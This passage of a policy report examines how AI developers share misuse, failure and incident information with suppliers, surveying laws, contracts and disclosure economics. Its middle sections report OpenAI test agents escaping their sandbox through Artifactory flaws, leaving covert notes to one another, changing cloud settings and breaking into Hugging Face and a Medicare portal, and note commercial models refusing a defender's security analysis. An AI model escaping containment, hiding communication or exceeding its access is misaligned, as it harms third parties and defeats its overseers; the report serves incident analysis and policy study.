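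BSA argued that many companies that build a model into an online service have no access to their customers' data, and that their contracts and privacy policies forbid them to look. Several more companies may stand between the developer and the eventual user, with no direct communication among them. If a customer runs the model on its own machines, the developer sees nothing after delivery. BSA thought deployers might be better placed to watch for misuse because they know what the model is for and how people act on its answers.

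The objection is persuasive for a small software company that has promised its customers confidentiality, but less so for a large cloud provider such as AWS, which already runs automatic abuse checks. Such a provider could tell the developer that it had suspended an account for fraud and pass on a payment trace without revealing any prompts. BSA's preference for deployers also leaves a gap, because a deployer may notice misuse first but, according to BSA itself, may have no way to tell the developer.

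### The graded record

Model failures do not appear in the table below, partly because a developer can often correct them alone. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. A chipmaker or cloud provider could have done little to help.

| Case | Kind of information | Recipient and its role | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler fault, 2025 | Component fault | Google's compiler team, as a supplier | Documented exchange |
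| Fake dating apps | Misuse case | Apple and Google, as app stores | Documented exchange |
| Political posts in Kenya | Threat indicator | Anthropic, as another developer | Documented exchange |
| Relay networks for virologists | Threat indicator | Unnamed partners, probably including a host | Company statement |
| Copying of Claude, February 2026 | Threat indicator | Unnamed clouds, probably as sellers of Claude | Company statement |
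| Frontier Model Forum pilot | Model flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Six developers, three of them linked to large clouds | Company statement |
| Flaws that attackers found in security products | Component fault | The products' makers | No public evidence |
| Attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model | Near miss | The AI companies under attack | No public evidence |

Only the compiler fault clearly reached a supplier in its role as a supplier. Cloud providers probably receive some threat indicators about misuse, but there is no documented case of a developer giving a compute provider a full account of how someone misused a model.

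### What outsiders can check

Outside assessments add little information. For its index, the Future of Life Institute looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information on any of them. It also called the use of the Forum's agreement unclear. The Forum has since published the permitted purposes and the names of the pilot members, which answers part of that criticism. The index has a heading for information sharing within the industry but none for suppliers, so a company could score well without telling its suppliers anything.

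Securities filings are a stricter test, because companies can face legal liability for misleading investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm with the filings of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Suitable filings from both before and after the incident were available in 1,901 cases. The companies reported only 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%.

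Companies do warn investors about AI in general terms. In half of the 1,901 cases, the company's filings mentioned the relevant type of risk before or after the incident. Such warnings have become more common since 2022, but companies seldom change them in response to incidents. A company revised its warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved after only 23 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues also found that filings covered the risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

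The 1.7% figure does not directly measure what companies tell suppliers. A company might tell Nvidia about a fault the same day and never mention it to investors, and the researchers did not look at private messages. They also relied on databases built largely from news coverage, which miss incidents that no journalist heard about, including most near misses.

The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the most relevant companies here, because they were private. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, which will subject it to the same disclosure rules. Those rules cover what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a warning to a cloud provider about one customer's stolen password would rarely qualify.

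## Who was told about OpenAI's agent incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They got out through flaws they had found in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran internally to supply the test environment with software packages. The case therefore involved two of OpenAI's tooling providers: JFrog, which makes Artifactory, and Hugging Face, which had OpenAI as a customer.

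All three companies have published accounts, so outsiders can check one company's dates against another's. Outsiders can rarely do this for exchanges between a developer and its suppliers.

### What each company knew, by date

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and its shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The rest come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) and OpenAI's first public account (2026), which it posted on 21 July and later updated.

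| Date in 2026 | What the company knew | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | No outside notice on record |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, and advised that the test could go on | No outside notice on record |
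| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and found that an intruder had taken control of Artifactory | JFrog, on 6 July, about one flaw |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI did not notice that agents had got out again and entered Hugging Face's systems | Nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had broken in, but not which model powered it | The public and law enforcement |
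| 17 July | OpenAI knew of the intrusion only from Hugging Face's announcement | It contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, about its own data |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI knew which product the agents had exploited | The public, without naming the product; JFrog, about the further flaw |
| 27 July | JFrog had a fix | Its customers and the public |
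| 28 July | OpenAI knew that agents had used four accounts on four other services | The public, with a promise to notify the services' owners |
| 26 August | OpenAI had reconstructed the events and the warning signs it had missed | The public |

### How OpenAI made the connection

On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI linked its own investigation to the intrusion. A monitoring tool had flagged odd activity around Artifactory the day before, but the responders at first saw no link to Hugging Face. Then they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its clean-up. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

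Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose it was, and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not where they had gone. A routine request to change some passwords connected the two incidents within a day. The companies had also been in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was then asking as a worried customer and apparently did not know that it was the source of the problem. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that also says OpenAI realised this after Hugging Face's announcement.

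An earlier warning would have been much more useful. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It could then have warned Hugging Face or stopped the agents. OpenAI made this estimate itself, with the benefit of hindsight.

### A route for the flaw, none for the behaviour

OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw a day after opening its security incident. It was following coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of privately telling a product's maker about a security flaw so that the maker can fix it before publication. In some cases, the law also requires this. JFrog had a security team to receive the report, and OpenAI later helped it reproduce the faults and check the repairs. According to *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), JFrog's release notes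 credit OpenAI with reporting eight separate flaws. JFrog also says that this was not the first such case and that the two companies' security teams work together continuously. This makes JFrog the best-documented example so far of a supplier with a standing channel to a frontier developer, at least for faults in its own product.

Hugging Face also found it easy to complain about a product it was using. It had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face said it was reporting the problem to the models' providers. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's.

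For weeks, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory. They used credentials OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw, so their behaviour had no obvious place in a vulnerability report. JFrog did not mention the notes in its statement of 27 July. It first mentioned them in its update of 5 August, after OpenAI had described them at Black Hat, a security conference. The update also warns customers that agents can turn even a leftover upload credential into a shared memory. JFrog may have known about the notes privately for some time. If it did not, it learned about an important use of its own product from a conference talk.

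The information would have been useful to JFrog's other customers. Any company that lets agents upload files to a shared server could have the same problem, and JFrog could have warned many of them.

OpenAI could not have passed on what its own responders had failed to understand. One team had seen the notes in late May. On 27 June, the responders on call knew that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI says that during the July incident, the significance of the notes was "not apparent" to the leaders in charge of the response. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from the conference that staff cleaned up the compromised system, and that the agents broke out again two days later without anyone noticing.

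OpenAI's explanation is that agents can misbehave in ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is writing a protocol that sets out which behaviour staff must escalate and who decides whether to notify affected parties "where appropriate". The protocol should help victims such as Hugging Face, but it may do less for a supplier like JFrog, because a company whose product worked as designed might not count as affected.

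### Was the disclosure immediate?

JFrog says that OpenAI disclosed the flaws "responsibly and immediately". This is true if measured from 5 July, when OpenAI's responders found the compromise, because they told JFrog the next day. A different flaw let the agents out in July. The agents first used it on 8 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and had told JFrog by 21 July.

OpenAI looks slower if the delay is measured from an earlier point. Agents took control of Artifactory on 26 June, and the alert came a day later, nine days before JFrog heard anything. An OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the first report. But a team can see that an agent is online without knowing that a supplier's product has a flaw, and OpenAI has not said when it identified the flaw behind the May episodes. "Immediately" therefore fairly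 describes how OpenAI acted once its security team understood a flaw, but it leaves out the time the team took to look.

JFrog's other claim about speed is harder to accept. In its August update, JFrog says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but it does not date that event. If it means 5 July, the system was patched only against the flaws JFrog knew about, because the agents got out again on 8 July through one that nobody had yet reported. If it means 19 July, the claim seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement on 21 July that it was still working with the maker on a patch.

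JFrog announced its fix for all customers on 27 July, three weeks after OpenAI's first report. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65618* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity agency, confirms that one Artifactory flaw was published that day. JFrog had protected its cloud customers by then, but those who ran Artifactory themselves, as OpenAI did, had to install the new version. JFrog's advisory list dates several more Artifactory flaws to 12 August, but OpenAI may or may not have reported them.

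JFrog has a commercial interest in this account. OpenAI is its customer, and the statement promotes JFrog as quick to fix problems and its cloud service as the safer choice. Complaining that OpenAI had been slow would not have served those interests. The date of 6 July comes from OpenAI, which has its own reasons to look prompt. Still, both parties to the exchange agree that it took place and what it was about, and JFrog's release notes support them.

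### Modal and OpenAI's cloud providers

The agents also passed through Modal, a company that rents out computing power. In its technical timeline of 27 July, Hugging Face named Modal as the outside infrastructure from which the agents had launched their attack. Two days later it corrected the post to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal's systems. One of Modal's customers had left an application open to anyone on the internet, and the agents had used it. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* gives the same account. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face made a further correction on 30 July, now saying that an unknown third party had set up the application.

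Modal does not mention any notice from OpenAI, though OpenAI had promised to notify the owners of the services involved and may well have done so. OpenAI's August report quotes Modal's assurance that its platform was safe, but the wording is the same as in Modal's public note, so the quotation does not show that the two companies had spoken. The episode shows one drawback of publishing before everyone has shared what they know, since for two days a compute provider appeared to have suffered a breach when it had not.

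There is no sign that Modal supplied OpenAI. OpenAI's cloud provider had a more direct interest in the case. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a cluster that OpenAI ran on a managed cloud service and used OpenAI's credentials to change settings in its public cloud environment. In its report, OpenAI does not name the provider or mention notifying it. OpenAI names Hugging Face and JFrog as affected companies it worked with, and lists its outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

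This case rates as "no public evidence" on the scale used for the misuse cases. OpenAI may have called the provider's security desk that night and seen no need to write about it. Or it may have decided that the problem was its own, because the agents were acting inside its account and OpenAI reports no failure in the provider's product. A warning could still have prompted the provider to preserve its logs and check other customers' accounts for the agents.

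### Withholding and not knowing

OpenAI did not tell Hugging Face before 20 July that its agents were behind the intrusion. OpenAI says it did not know. A duty to share information would have changed nothing that week unless it had also made OpenAI investigate more thoroughly.

By contrast, OpenAI did not publish a case involving DseWiki, a German-language coding forum where agents made more than 15,000 edits in activity that went back to mid-May. Researchers documented the activity, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about it for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it chose not to publish the case because it resembled others it had already shared. OpenAI therefore withheld the case deliberately, whether or not fear of litigation played a part. It also said it was past time to define standards for when and how it shares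 such incidents.

A developer can withhold a detail from the public while sharing it with the supplier. On 21 July, OpenAI described the exploited software without naming it, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out the omission. The software was Artifactory, and its supplier, JFrog, already knew about the flaw. Naming Artifactory before a fix was available could have helped attackers find the flaw. OpenAI named it on 28 July, the day after JFrog's announcement.

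An OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this happened on 18 June. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, twelve weeks later, and that its review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Albanese complained about the delay, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

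Those two dates give the total delay but not how much of it came after OpenAI learned of the breach. If OpenAI discovered the access only when it reviewed old records in late summer, it was unaware of the breach for most of the twelve weeks, but if its staff knew in June, it stayed silent for most of that time. Some of the later delay seems to have arisen in Canberra, where emails and text messages obtained from the government show hold-ups, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

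Services Australia was a victim, not a supplier, so its case does not directly show how OpenAI treats suppliers. Suppliers do not necessarily wait longer than victims, even though victims normally have the stronger claim to be told. That same summer, JFrog learned of the flaw in its software within a day of the responders finding it, because OpenAI needed a repair and knew whom to ask.

### Nineteen cases and tens of thousands of episodes

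In September, OpenAI began publishing agent incidents under a new process. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described the first six on 16 September. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported a total of 19, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but took months to discover or disclose them.

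OpenAI selects the cases it publishes, so the count of 19 measures what it tells the public. The count doesn't show whether a supplier was privately warned about one of these incidents in June or read about it in the news in October. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models broke into real systems during testing.

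The number of unpublished episodes is far larger. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The report relies on unnamed sources, and its figure includes both failed and successful attempts, as well as tests in which researchers were trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, but Anthropic had designed those tasks so that the model could not solve them any other way.

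Nobody has said how many of these episodes involved a supplier's product, so the Axios figure does not show that developers are withholding tens of thousands of warnings from their suppliers. It does suggest that near misses are common and that forwarding all of them would be useless. If there were 20,000 episodes and one in a hundred exposed a weakness in a supplier's sandbox, monitoring tool or cloud service, 200 reports would be worth reading, but the developer would first have to separate them from the other 19,800. OpenAI's responders could not do this reliably in June, even though they had the warning.

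## What AI laws and supply contracts require

None of the main AI laws in force in Europe or the United States in 2026 required OpenAI to tell JFrog about the flaws in Artifactory, or to tell its cloud provider that agents had changed settings in its account. Most of these laws require developers to notify an authority. A few require one company to inform another, but generally they require a supplier to explain its product to a customer, or the user of an AI system to alert the company that sold it. A European cybersecurity law contains the clearest duty to inform the maker of a component, which starts in December 2027.

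### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies many of its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices. Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts such a system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. If a software firm sells a hiring tool built on Claude, the firm is the provider, the employer that uses the tool is the deployer, and Anthropic is one of the firm's suppliers.

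The current text of Article 25(4) requires a provider and the companies that supply it with models, tools, services or components to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). The help must be enough for the provider to meet its own obligations under the Act. Companies that offer tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

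The provider does not have to give the supplier any information in return, though the two could agree to this in the same contract. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may recommend voluntary model terms for these contracts, which could easily include a clause requiring it.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which strengthened suppliers' duties to their customers. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that customer about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. This is the closest the Act comes to making companies share failure data with each other, and the data goes from the provider to the customer. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) also lets authorities fine companies that breach this duty or Article 25(4) up to €15 million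 or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms.

Article 26 requires deployers to report problems to the AI system's provider, but not to suppliers further up the chain. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In draft guidance, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A deployer must also report the risk and stop using the system if it has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed. This duty could cover near misses, since it applies even if nobody has been harmed.

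Under Article 73, the provider then reports the serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days. The provider must also investigate the cause. According to Taylor Wessing, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

The cause of an incident may lie in a part that another company made. Schnurr points out that Article 73 requires the provider to cooperate with the authorities but does not require the companies in the chain to cooperate with each other. A supplier has to help with an investigation only as far as Article 25(4) covers it. Schnurr suggests that an agreement under that article could require the supplier to answer the provider's questions after an incident, report incidents in other systems that use the same input, and promptly deliver patches or decisions about recalls.

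The first would give the supplier some information, because the provider can hardly ask for help with an incident without describing it. The second depends on the supplier having heard about incidents at its other customers, but the Act does not generally require those customers to tell it.

### Who would hear about a faulty hiring tool

Suppose the hiring tool runs on Amazon's cloud and begins rejecting older applicants to a supermarket chain. The supermarket tells the software firm and then the authority. The software firm files its own report and asks Anthropic whether Claude has shown this bias before, which is how Anthropic learns of the failure. Amazon finds out only if the software firm needs Amazon's server logs, and Nvidia probably never finds out.

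If the software firm bought Claude through Bedrock, its contract is with Amazon. Schnurr recommends limiting Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider for the high-risk system. The software firm would then take its question to Amazon, which would pass it to Anthropic under whatever contract those two have. Amazon could therefore learn about a failure of Claude before Anthropic did, but as a seller of the model, not as a supplier of computing power.

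Schnurr would also let suppliers decline questions not tied to a specific legal obligation of the provider. This would protect a supplier with thousands of customers from large numbers of vague requests and reduce what the supplier learns by accident.

These rules have had little practical effect so far. The Digital Omnibus postponed Articles 25 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure.

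Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so Article 73 probably won't apply to any system until December 2027.

### Incidents involving frontier models

Frontier developers also have duties under Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, they have had to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities. The Commission has since issued a template for these reports, which states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

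Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for developers that sign it, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories commit to report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. They must keep the records for at least five years.

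The reports would interest a supplier because each includes the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective action and a root cause analysis. If an agent had escaped through a flaw in its sandbox, the developer would presumably have to explain this to the AI Office. The sandbox's maker would learn of it only if the developer or the AI Office chose to share it.

Signatories must also give downstream developers, users and other third parties a clear way to report incidents to them. A cloud provider could use that channel to warn Anthropic about something it noticed on its servers, but the commitment does not entitle the provider to similar reports from Anthropic.

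Most of these rules concern serious harm, whatever its cause, but China has one that deals directly with misuse. According to the Future of Life Institute, China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require companies to report unlawful AI-generated content and any misuse by users to the relevant authorities. The Institute notes that the rule is mainly about controlling information, not catastrophic risk. It doesn't require companies to report to suppliers either.

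### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

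The definition is narrow. Tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), stealing them or losing control of the model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could qualify only under the deception provision. Using a chatbot to write scam messages would not qualify. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so a supplier cannot use that law to get a copy.

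New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a shorter deadline than under SB 53. As in California, developers report to the state, in this case to a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

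The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws and set up a national database of them. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced the federal bill on 18 June 2026, and the committee approved an amended version a week later by 29 votes to 0. In *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross compares the proposed database to NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which organisations worldwide use to learn about software security flaws.

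Such a database could be more useful to suppliers than a confidential report to a regulator, since they might be able to search it for their own products. The bill defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intended or caused harm, so near misses would count. However, the bill leaves NIST and those it consults to work out which flaws should become public. Developers would not have to submit anything, and nobody would have to alert the supplier concerned.

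Two other House bills would make reporting compulsory. One, introduced on 25 June, would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would set national standards for incident reporting and audits. Its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, so it could replace parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

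### A duty to tell the component's maker

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for "products with digital elements", which means most hardware and software sold in the EU. Article 13(6), which Cyberday's *Article 13.6* quotes in full, requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, even if the component is open source. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must also share the code or documentation with them.

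The manufacturer must do this "upon identifying" the vulnerability, with no fixed number of days. The duty applies even when the flaw is harmless in the finished product, according to Sorena's summary of the Commission's guidance. For example, a company that finds a vulnerability in a software library must still report it if the company has switched off the feature that exposes it. The library's maker can then protect other users.

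Article 13(6) and most of the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. The separate duty to notify authorities started on 11 September 2026. It covers severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, manufacturers have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification.

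AI products are not exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act. The Digital Omnibus confirms that a high-risk AI system can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act. It is less clear which hosted services the Cyber Resilience Act covers. It applies to a manufacturer's own remote processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The Act therefore probably covers a ChatGPT or Claude app that users install, along with the developer's own software behind it. It probably doesn't cover a model that customers reach only through a website or a programming interface, because EU law generally leaves such services to a separate directive on network security.

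Article 13(6) would not clearly have required either of the two best-documented warnings from a developer to a supplier. OpenAI ran Artifactory internally rather than building it into a product, so it would probably have had no duty to tell JFrog. The fault in Google's compiler made Claude output the wrong words, but it was not a security weakness, and it affected Anthropic's servers rather than a component of a product Anthropic sold. The article also would not cover the flaws that Anthropic saw attackers find in other companies' security products, unless Anthropic used those products as components.

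Article 13(6) does not cover other kinds of information, such as misuse cases and threat indicators. It is strongest on component faults, which developers already have some reason to report, but it could still matter when a developer has found a workaround and no longer needs the supplier's help.

### Which way each rule points

| Rule | Who must tell whom | About what | Deadline | Applies from | Direction |
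|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Supplier tells the provider of a high-risk system | Whatever the provider needs to comply | Set by contract | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Down |
| AI Act, Article 25(2) | Original provider tells a customer that makes its system high-risk | Known limitations and failure modes | None stated | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Down |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer tells the provider, then authorities | Serious incidents | Immediately | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Up one link, then to an authority |
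| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system tells a national authority | Serious incidents | Normally 15 days | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably December 2027 in practice | To an authority |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Frontier developer tells the AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 | To an authority |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatory tells the AI Office | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | When a developer signs | To an authority |
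| China's Interim Measures | AI service tells authorities | Unlawful content and user misuse | No fixed number of days | 2023 | To an authority |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer tells California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 1 January 2026 | To an authority |
| RAISE Act | Large developer tells New York | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | To an authority |
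| H.R. 9333 | Nobody; reports are voluntary | AI flaws | None | Not law | To a shared database |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13(6) | Manufacturer tells the component's maker | Vulnerabilities in the component | On identifying them | 11 December 2027 | **Up** |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer tells authorities | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 24 hours for a first warning | 11 September 2026 | To an authority |

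### Security notices and misuse notices in cloud terms

Contracts can require disclosures that the law does not, and cloud providers' standard terms require customers to report some problems. In 2025, Google Cloud's terms required customers to notify Google promptly of any unauthorised use of its services. Microsoft's data protection terms similarly required customers to report promptly any possible misuse of their accounts or passwords, and any security incidents related to Microsoft's services.

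These clauses cover unauthorized access. If a thief used a stolen password to enter Anthropic's account at Google Cloud, Anthropic would have to tell Google. The clause would probably not apply if a fraudster paid for Claude and used it to write phishing messages, because nobody would have entered the cloud account without permission.

Cloud providers deal with the fraudster through acceptable-use rules, which forbid illegal activity and make the customer responsible for its own users. AWS's standard agreement in 2025 required a customer that learned of a violation by one of its users to suspend that user's access immediately, but did not require the customer to inform AWS. A developer that bans the fraudster without telling its cloud provider has therefore complied with such terms. The provider may never learn that the fraudster also rents servers from it directly.

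The incident in which OpenAI's agents changed settings in the company's cloud account is harder to classify, because OpenAI had not approved the changes but no outsider had broken in. Microsoft's wording would probably cover it as a security incident, while Google's would cover it only if a customer's own software can be an unauthorised user. OpenAI has not named the provider, so outsiders cannot tell which terms applied.

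Standard terms are a weak guide to the contracts frontier developers sign, because a customer that commits billions of dollars can negotiate. The public terms may be roughly where those negotiations started.

### What filings and the joint safety board reveal

Public companies' filings disclose some terms of the negotiated contracts, mostly financial ones. CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to AI companies, disclosed in March 2025 that its contract with OpenAI was worth up to $11.9 billion. The terms reported from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus concern spending, capacity and competition. Anthropic warned investors about what its suppliers might learn from its operations, but none of the reported terms requires it to tell them about misuse.

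Such a clause could exist without appearing in a filing. US securities rules require companies to file certain important contracts, including those on which their business substantially depends, but let them black out terms that are not material to investors and that they treat as confidential. A promise to hold a monthly call about abusive accounts would probably qualify. It might also be in an operating manual that the companies never file.

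Microsoft and OpenAI have had a more visible arrangement, a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed powerful models such as GPT-4 before release. A cloud provider can learn a good deal from such a board about how a model fails in testing. However, Microsoft was also about to put the models into its own products, which explains the reviews better than its role as OpenAI's cloud provider does. Public descriptions of the board cover release decisions and do not mention regular reports on misuse afterwards. It is unclear whether the board has continued to meet since the two companies loosened their partnership in October 2025.

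Confidential contracts could therefore provide for a good deal of sharing, with terms such as named security contacts, deadlines for warnings or rules on which of a cloud provider's staff may see those warnings. They could equally forbid a supplier to pass a warning on, or not mention the subject. From December 2027, companies that supply high-risk systems in the EU will need written agreements on the help they give. Regulators may be able to inspect these agreements, but the AI Act does not require anyone to publish them.

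## The economics of staying silent

When no law or known contract requires a developer to warn a supplier, the developer weighs the benefits of a warning against its risks. Economists have modelled similar choices for decades, mostly about whether to disclose a product's quality, a sales forecast or a security breach. Their models help explain why developers report some things and withhold others, although several of the assumptions fit the AI supply chain badly.

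### A buyer that knows more than its supplier

Information asymmetry means one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. In the usual example, the seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer has to guess. With misuse and failure data, the positions are mostly reversed, because the developer is the buyer and knows more than the cloud provider about what its models do on the provider's machines. A suspicious car buyer can offer less or walk away, but a cloud provider that suspects a developer of withholding information about fraudsters could do the same only by risking a contract worth billions.

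Economists distinguish hidden information from hidden effort. Hidden information is something one party already knows, such as that an agent escaped its sandbox. Hidden effort is work the other party cannot observe, such as how carefully the developer looks for escapes. A duty to disclose addresses only hidden information, so it would not have helped Hugging Face in mid-July 2026.

Suppliers' effort is also hard to observe. A developer that reports a fraudster to a cloud provider usually cannot see whether anyone there investigates, and it has less reason to report if it doubts that anyone will.

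### Why silence should unravel

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a firm may be unable to hide bad news even when no one requires it to disclose. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) outlines the reasoning, which economists call unravelling. The firm with the best news discloses it, so the audience thinks less of every firm that stays silent. The firm with the next best news then discloses too, and so on.

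Suppose that each developer had 0, 5 or 10 serious incidents last year, with equal probability, and that a supplier gives better terms to developers it thinks had fewer. A developer can stay silent but cannot lie. If they all stayed silent, the supplier would assume the average, which is 5. A developer with no incidents would therefore gain by publishing its record. Once those developers had published, the supplier would know that the silent ones had 5 or 10, and would assume 7.5. A developer with 5 incidents would then gain by publishing too. Only developers with 10 would stay silent, and the supplier could infer that they had 10.

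This works only if the supplier can check the figure, knows that every developer has one, and responds to silence by offering worse terms. It is hard to imagine Nvidia charging a developer more for chips because it had heard nothing about fraud. The developer must also know what its audience wants to hear, and the blog's title refers to a case where it doesn't. A cloud provider might take ten reported incidents as a sign that the developer is careless or that its monitoring catches everything.

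### When silence might mean ignorance

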